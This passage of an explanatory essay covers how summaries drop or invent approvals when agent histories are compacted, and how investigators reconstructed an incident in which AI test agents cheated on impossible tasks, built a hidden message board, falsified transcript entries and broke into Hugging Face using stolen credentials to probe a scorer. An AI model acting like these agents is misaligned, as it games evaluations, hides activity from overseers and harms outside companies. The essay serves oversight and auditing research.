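A reviewer who doubts a summary can usually open the transcript, but an agent may have only the summary. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, the software has the model summarise the work so far, drops most of the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Suppose the coordinator compacts its history while the refund waits overnight for a staff member. If the summary contains only "the hotel waived the fee", the coordinator continues the next morning without the deadline, and its later messages will be consistent with everything it can read.

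Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, cites *Governance Decay*, an earlier study in which agents took prohibited actions after compaction dropped a safety rule. Chu studied the opposite problem, summaries that add permissions or restrictions. Two small models did invented office and coding tasks, and a ledger recorded what each task allowed. On new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that the ledger didn't support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false approval. These rates are probably too low, because two AI readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and human readers who checked a sample found more errors than the AI readers did.

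In one case, a person had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still described the change as approved on a condition. To test whether such false sentences affect what agents do, Chu restored the run to the moment of compaction and let the agent continue four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the false sentence. Across two sets of cases, agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the false approvals and 7 of 120 without them. Chu combined these sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 runs to 11 of 48.

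The main planned test, on false restrictions, found no clear effect. Agents asked for unnecessary confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the filler. Many of these restrictions seem to have followed a rejected request in which the agent had named the wrong target. Removing the sentence didn't give the next agent the right target. A follow-up test did find an effect, but Chu calls it fragile.

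Larger models have similar problems. Chu cites an OpenAI report that found instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in some of the summaries models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and reported lower rates after it improved its training. If 1.3% of the airline's refunds involved a false approval, that would be 130 refunds a day.

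Even a correct summary may help less than expected. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested agents that received condensed lessons from earlier runs. The agents did worse on web tasks without the lessons, but corrupting the lessons or replacing them with filler made almost no difference. Those lessons came from other tasks, so agents may pay more attention to a summary of their current task, as the false approvals suggest. Still, the airline can't assume that the coordinator will act on a deadline just because the summary mentions it.

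Because of compaction, the airline has to save the text from before and after each summary so reviewers can read both. If it stores only what the coordinator could read at the end of the run, the hotel's reply may be missing.

### What can be repaired, and at what cost

The airline can link every claim in a summary to the message it came from. Anyone who follows the link from "the hotel waived the fee" will see the deadline. If each request summary contains five claims, and a model reads 1,000 tokens to check each one, the checks add 50 million tokens a day to the 600 million that the summariser already reads. That seems a reasonable amount of extra reading to catch invented claims, though the coding study suggests that the checking model may accept too many claims. Links can't reveal an event that the summary omits, and they don't preserve the order of events. Wang and colleagues point out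 in their survey of agent traces that two different runs can have the same links between claims and evidence.

Another approach is to shorten the record without rewriting the messages. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) presents a program, VCC, that produces three views of a run with shared line numbers. The full view contains everything word for word. A second view reduces each tool call to one line that points back to the full text, and a third selects the parts that match a chosen test of relevance. If the airline searched for "waive", a simplified version of the third view might look like this:

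```
line 412   hotel agent    waived if cancelled before 6 pm
line 431   coordinator    fee waived
```

This keeps the wording, the speakers and the order. If every refund produced two such lines of about ten tokens each, a person could read the whole day's lines in 10 or 11 hours. But a reviewer who searched for "error" would see neither line, and no search finds a message that an agent should have sent but didn't. In VCC's test, an agent learning from earlier runs received the views, so the test didn't measure whether they help reviewers find more faults.

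Fixed questions are better at exposing missing steps. The airline could require every summary to answer "Did the hotel set a condition? Quote it" and "Did the policy agent see the hotel's terms?", much like the rubrics that automated reviewers use, so that an empty answer is visible. *GenMem* (2026) uses a form with nine fields for summaries of agents' runs, including one for weak evidence, and instructs the model not to invent tools, sources or calculations. That instruction may help, but it includes no check that the model obeys. The bigger limitation is that a form can't include a question nobody has thought of, so it is poor at finding new kinds of fault. It also needs questions about the whole request, or it will miss a check that each agent left to the other.

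The airline could also have two models write separate summaries and compare them. If each model leaves out the deadline in 30% of cases, and their omissions are independent, both leave it out in only 9%. Using two models doubles the reading to 1.2 billion tokens a day, and reviewers would have to separate real differences from differences in wording. The software should show reviewers the disagreements instead of merging the summaries, because a merged version may drop a detail that appears in only one. As with two automated reviewers, the models' omissions may not be independent, and neither model can fit every unusual refund into a 200-token group summary.

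Each of these remedies works better if the airline keeps the original text, which costs little to store, for as long as its privacy rules allow. Staff can then compare a random sample of transcripts with their summaries, including summaries that report nothing unusual, and measure how often the summaries omit something important. Even the full text won't contain the hotel agent's internal steps, or anything else that nobody recorded.

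An archive also doesn't help an agent that can't search it. For handovers, the wording of the agents' instructions may be the easiest thing to fix. When Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries containing false restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The number of requests for required approvals barely changed. The airline could go further and have the coordinator fetch the hotel's original message before requesting a payment.

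## What investigators could establish from 70,000 agent messages

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were not serving customers, and according to its technical report, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the agents' full ability.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, some discovered they could leave notes for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. Within hours they could produce the answers the test required, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models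 and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as outside investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up a scorer that read transcripts.

The investigators came from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and mistakes in unusual detail, so the case is a good test of whether anyone can review agents' messages on this scale.

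### The data and the budget

The agents had written their messages as folder names in Artifactory's cache, a store of recently used files. The part of the cache they used contained about 20 million entries, and about 1.2 million of these began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for their messages. Roughly 87% of the "zz" entries were pieces of files that agents had split up to send. After grouping the pieces, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and they expected to find a few thousand more among the entries they couldn't classify. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the remaining 18.8 million entries, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

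Many of the messages make little sense on their own. This was the first on the board:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The agent wanted ideas because the flaw it was supposed to exploit led nowhere, but a reader needs its transcript to understand that.

The investigators' other main source was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, and OpenAI withheld more exact figures. If they averaged 3 million tokens, three people working full-time and reading at a normal speed would need more than 30 years to read all 3.9 billion tokens.

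The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the models could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Getting a model to read everything once was no longer the hard part, since at the higher limit one pass would take about ten minutes for 3.9 billion tokens and a minute and a half for the airline's 600 million.

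### Were the transcripts complete?

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains. That search may have missed agents that helped the attackers without doing anything conspicuous, so the investigators needed to know how much of the activity the search had left out.

They could check because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same messages. The method has three steps:

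1. Pick 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out pieces of files.
2. Search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each message and the exact step at which it did so.
3. Use the share of messages with a known writer to estimate how much of the activity the transcripts cover.

Of the first 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then did the same for about 300 messages about the attack and found the writers of 25% of them. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, which account for ordinary sampling error.

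| Transcripts | Who searched | Messages checked | Writer found | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 285 | Investigators | 15 about the attack | 3 | 4–48% |
| First 285 | OpenAI | The same 15 | 6 | 16–68% |
| First 285 | OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20–30% |
| Final 1,300 | Investigators | 100 on any subject | 99 | 95–100% |

Fifteen messages are too few for a firm conclusion. Finding six writers doesn't rule out that the transcripts held most of the attack activity, but OpenAI's larger sample showed that they held a minority. The rise from three to six also shows that the method can underestimate coverage, because the search can miss writers that are in the transcripts.

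The check led OpenAI to give the investigators more transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had proposed a broader dataset on August 3, but OpenAI kept to the existing transcripts because collecting more would take substantial time. After the investigators reported that they probably had only a minority of the attack activity, OpenAI confirmed this and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI selected these by a much simpler rule, taking every run of the test between July 7 and July 13 that mentioned the board's location followed by "zz".

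In this larger set, an AI agent working for the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact steps that produced them. For six more, it found the likely writer but not the step. (The table in the report lists seven of these, so its rows add up to 101.) Some transcripts ended before the agent's last messages, in one case more than three hours before. Other gaps arose when the system reset an agent's machine and erased part of its transcript. In its reasoning, one agent mentions messages it had written but didn't remember sending.

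Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is a reasonable best estimate, though a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a share of about 95%.

Tracing messages to their writers can reveal that a transcript is missing, but not that a message is. Some agents had tried to delete messages, and the investigators saw none succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the system running the board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the cache. A hash chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere would have exposed any deletion. The investigators also listed the messages in the transcripts. The list contained about 110,000, partly because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post, so a message's absence from the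 board was weak evidence that someone had deleted it.

The check also covered only messages sent through Artifactory, and agents had exchanged files through outside services too. OpenAI estimated that this part of the cache held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on Artifactory, but the investigators didn't examine that figure closely.

### What the larger set revealed

On their third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, usually that of an important coordinator. On the first two visits, they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. While active, this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed its work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that could be traced back to it.

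The messages alone were enough to count the assignments, but not to tell whether anyone acted on them. With the transcripts, the investigators could identify which agents had read a message and what they did next. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. The investigators also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts.

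### Reconstructing the times

To put events in order, the investigators needed to know when each step happened, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. Agents often saw the time while working, for example when they asked the computer for the date. The investigators' software collected these times and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, step 120 would get the time 14:10.

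They tested this by hiding a known time, estimating it from the times around it and comparing the two. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures are probably too favourable, because known times tend to cluster and the test worked best where there were many of them. The worst error was about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 steps. The investigators had estimated ten of these, and those estimates were right to within a few minutes.

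That is accurate enough for a chart of activity by the hour, but not for establishing which of two agents had an idea first if they had it a minute apart. Where one agent read another's message, the investigators could tell the order without the times.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Their main method was the classifier sweep, in which the model read every transcript in sections and looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents without any clear benefit. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, examined some transcripts further and wrote a report. The investigators ran twelve sweeps on the full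 set.

In one sweep, the model searched for agents that tried to warn a human about what was happening. It found none that did, and between three and six that briefly considered it. Nobody could have established this by reading a few dozen transcripts, but the model may have missed some cases, as it overlooked several falsified entries that the investigators knew about in another sweep.

The results also depended on how strictly the model interpreted its instructions. The model found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier versions of the question, with looser criteria that also counted some other ways of deceiving the scorer, produced estimates of around 50%.

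Some mistakes were factual errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These errors were hard to catch because the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often difficult to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

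The investigators didn't have time to use all of the analysis. For three of the twelve sweeps, including one about how the agents organised themselves into teams, they used little of the analysis from the full set. The models had reduced billions of tokens to a thousand pages, but that was still more than three people could read and check in six days.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

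This is worse than a random error because checking with a second copy of the model made the account more lenient. Wijk and colleagues worry that the examples and summaries they received were too charitable about the agents' reasoning, or made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. Asking the model to state plainly whether an action was authorised might help, and the investigators got somewhat better results after changing their prompts.

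GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation, since about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected one. A model from another company might have been less sympathetic to the agents, but OpenAI would have had to let it read the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Their firmest findings are ones someone can check against particular messages, such as when an agent posted stolen credentials and who used them. Claims about what agents typically wanted depend more on which examples the analysis agents chose to show the researchers.

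### Working on OpenAI's terms

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13. The period formally began on June 26, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and how training had produced the behaviour.

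METR had just argued that investigators need much more than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and, on their third visit, saw nearly complete transcripts. They had no chance to study the training data, and they couldn't run the internal model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

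OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report had more than 100. Some deletions prevent readers from checking a result. For instance, the investigators calculated that machine resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, then lowered this to 3–4%. OpenAI removed the reasons for the change. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

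Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment apart from the free credit, and they say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. But they also say that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

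The answer is candid, but readers can't tell which passages the concerns affected. The completeness check is probably the most trustworthy part, because the method is public and OpenAI repeated an early version with a larger sample. The report's tone and emphasis deserve more caution.

### How OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covers a longer period and draws on a review of millions of training and testing runs. OpenAI used some of the METR and Redwood findings in it, so agreement between the two reports isn't fully independent confirmation.

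Both reports treat the impossible tasks as a major cause. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22% of the test's 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI and the outside investigators give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions, while the investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. The investigators' explanation fits the order of events better, since the agents could already produce the required answers more than a day before the attack. But the agents had various reasons for joining, and OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to convince the scorer that they hadn't cheated.

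OpenAI's report and the outside investigators' findings also appear to conflict over the falsified entries. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet the investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like these. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts the investigators received. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't comment on the difference.

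OpenAI's report also covers the weeks when someone could have stopped the agents. Around May 26, an internal team observed an agent using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The server failed on July 4 after heavy traffic from the agents. OpenAI investigated and replaced it, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of the agents' communication, and testing resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

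On July 19, an alert about unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems finally exposed the agents. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. By then the first messages on the main board were more than eleven days old. OpenAI had a record of what the agents were planning, but it didn't discover them by reading that record.

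OpenAI now plans to monitor agents' reasoning more closely. In preliminary tests, its automatic reviewer, which checks certain actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. Those runs all came from the incident, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised across the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.
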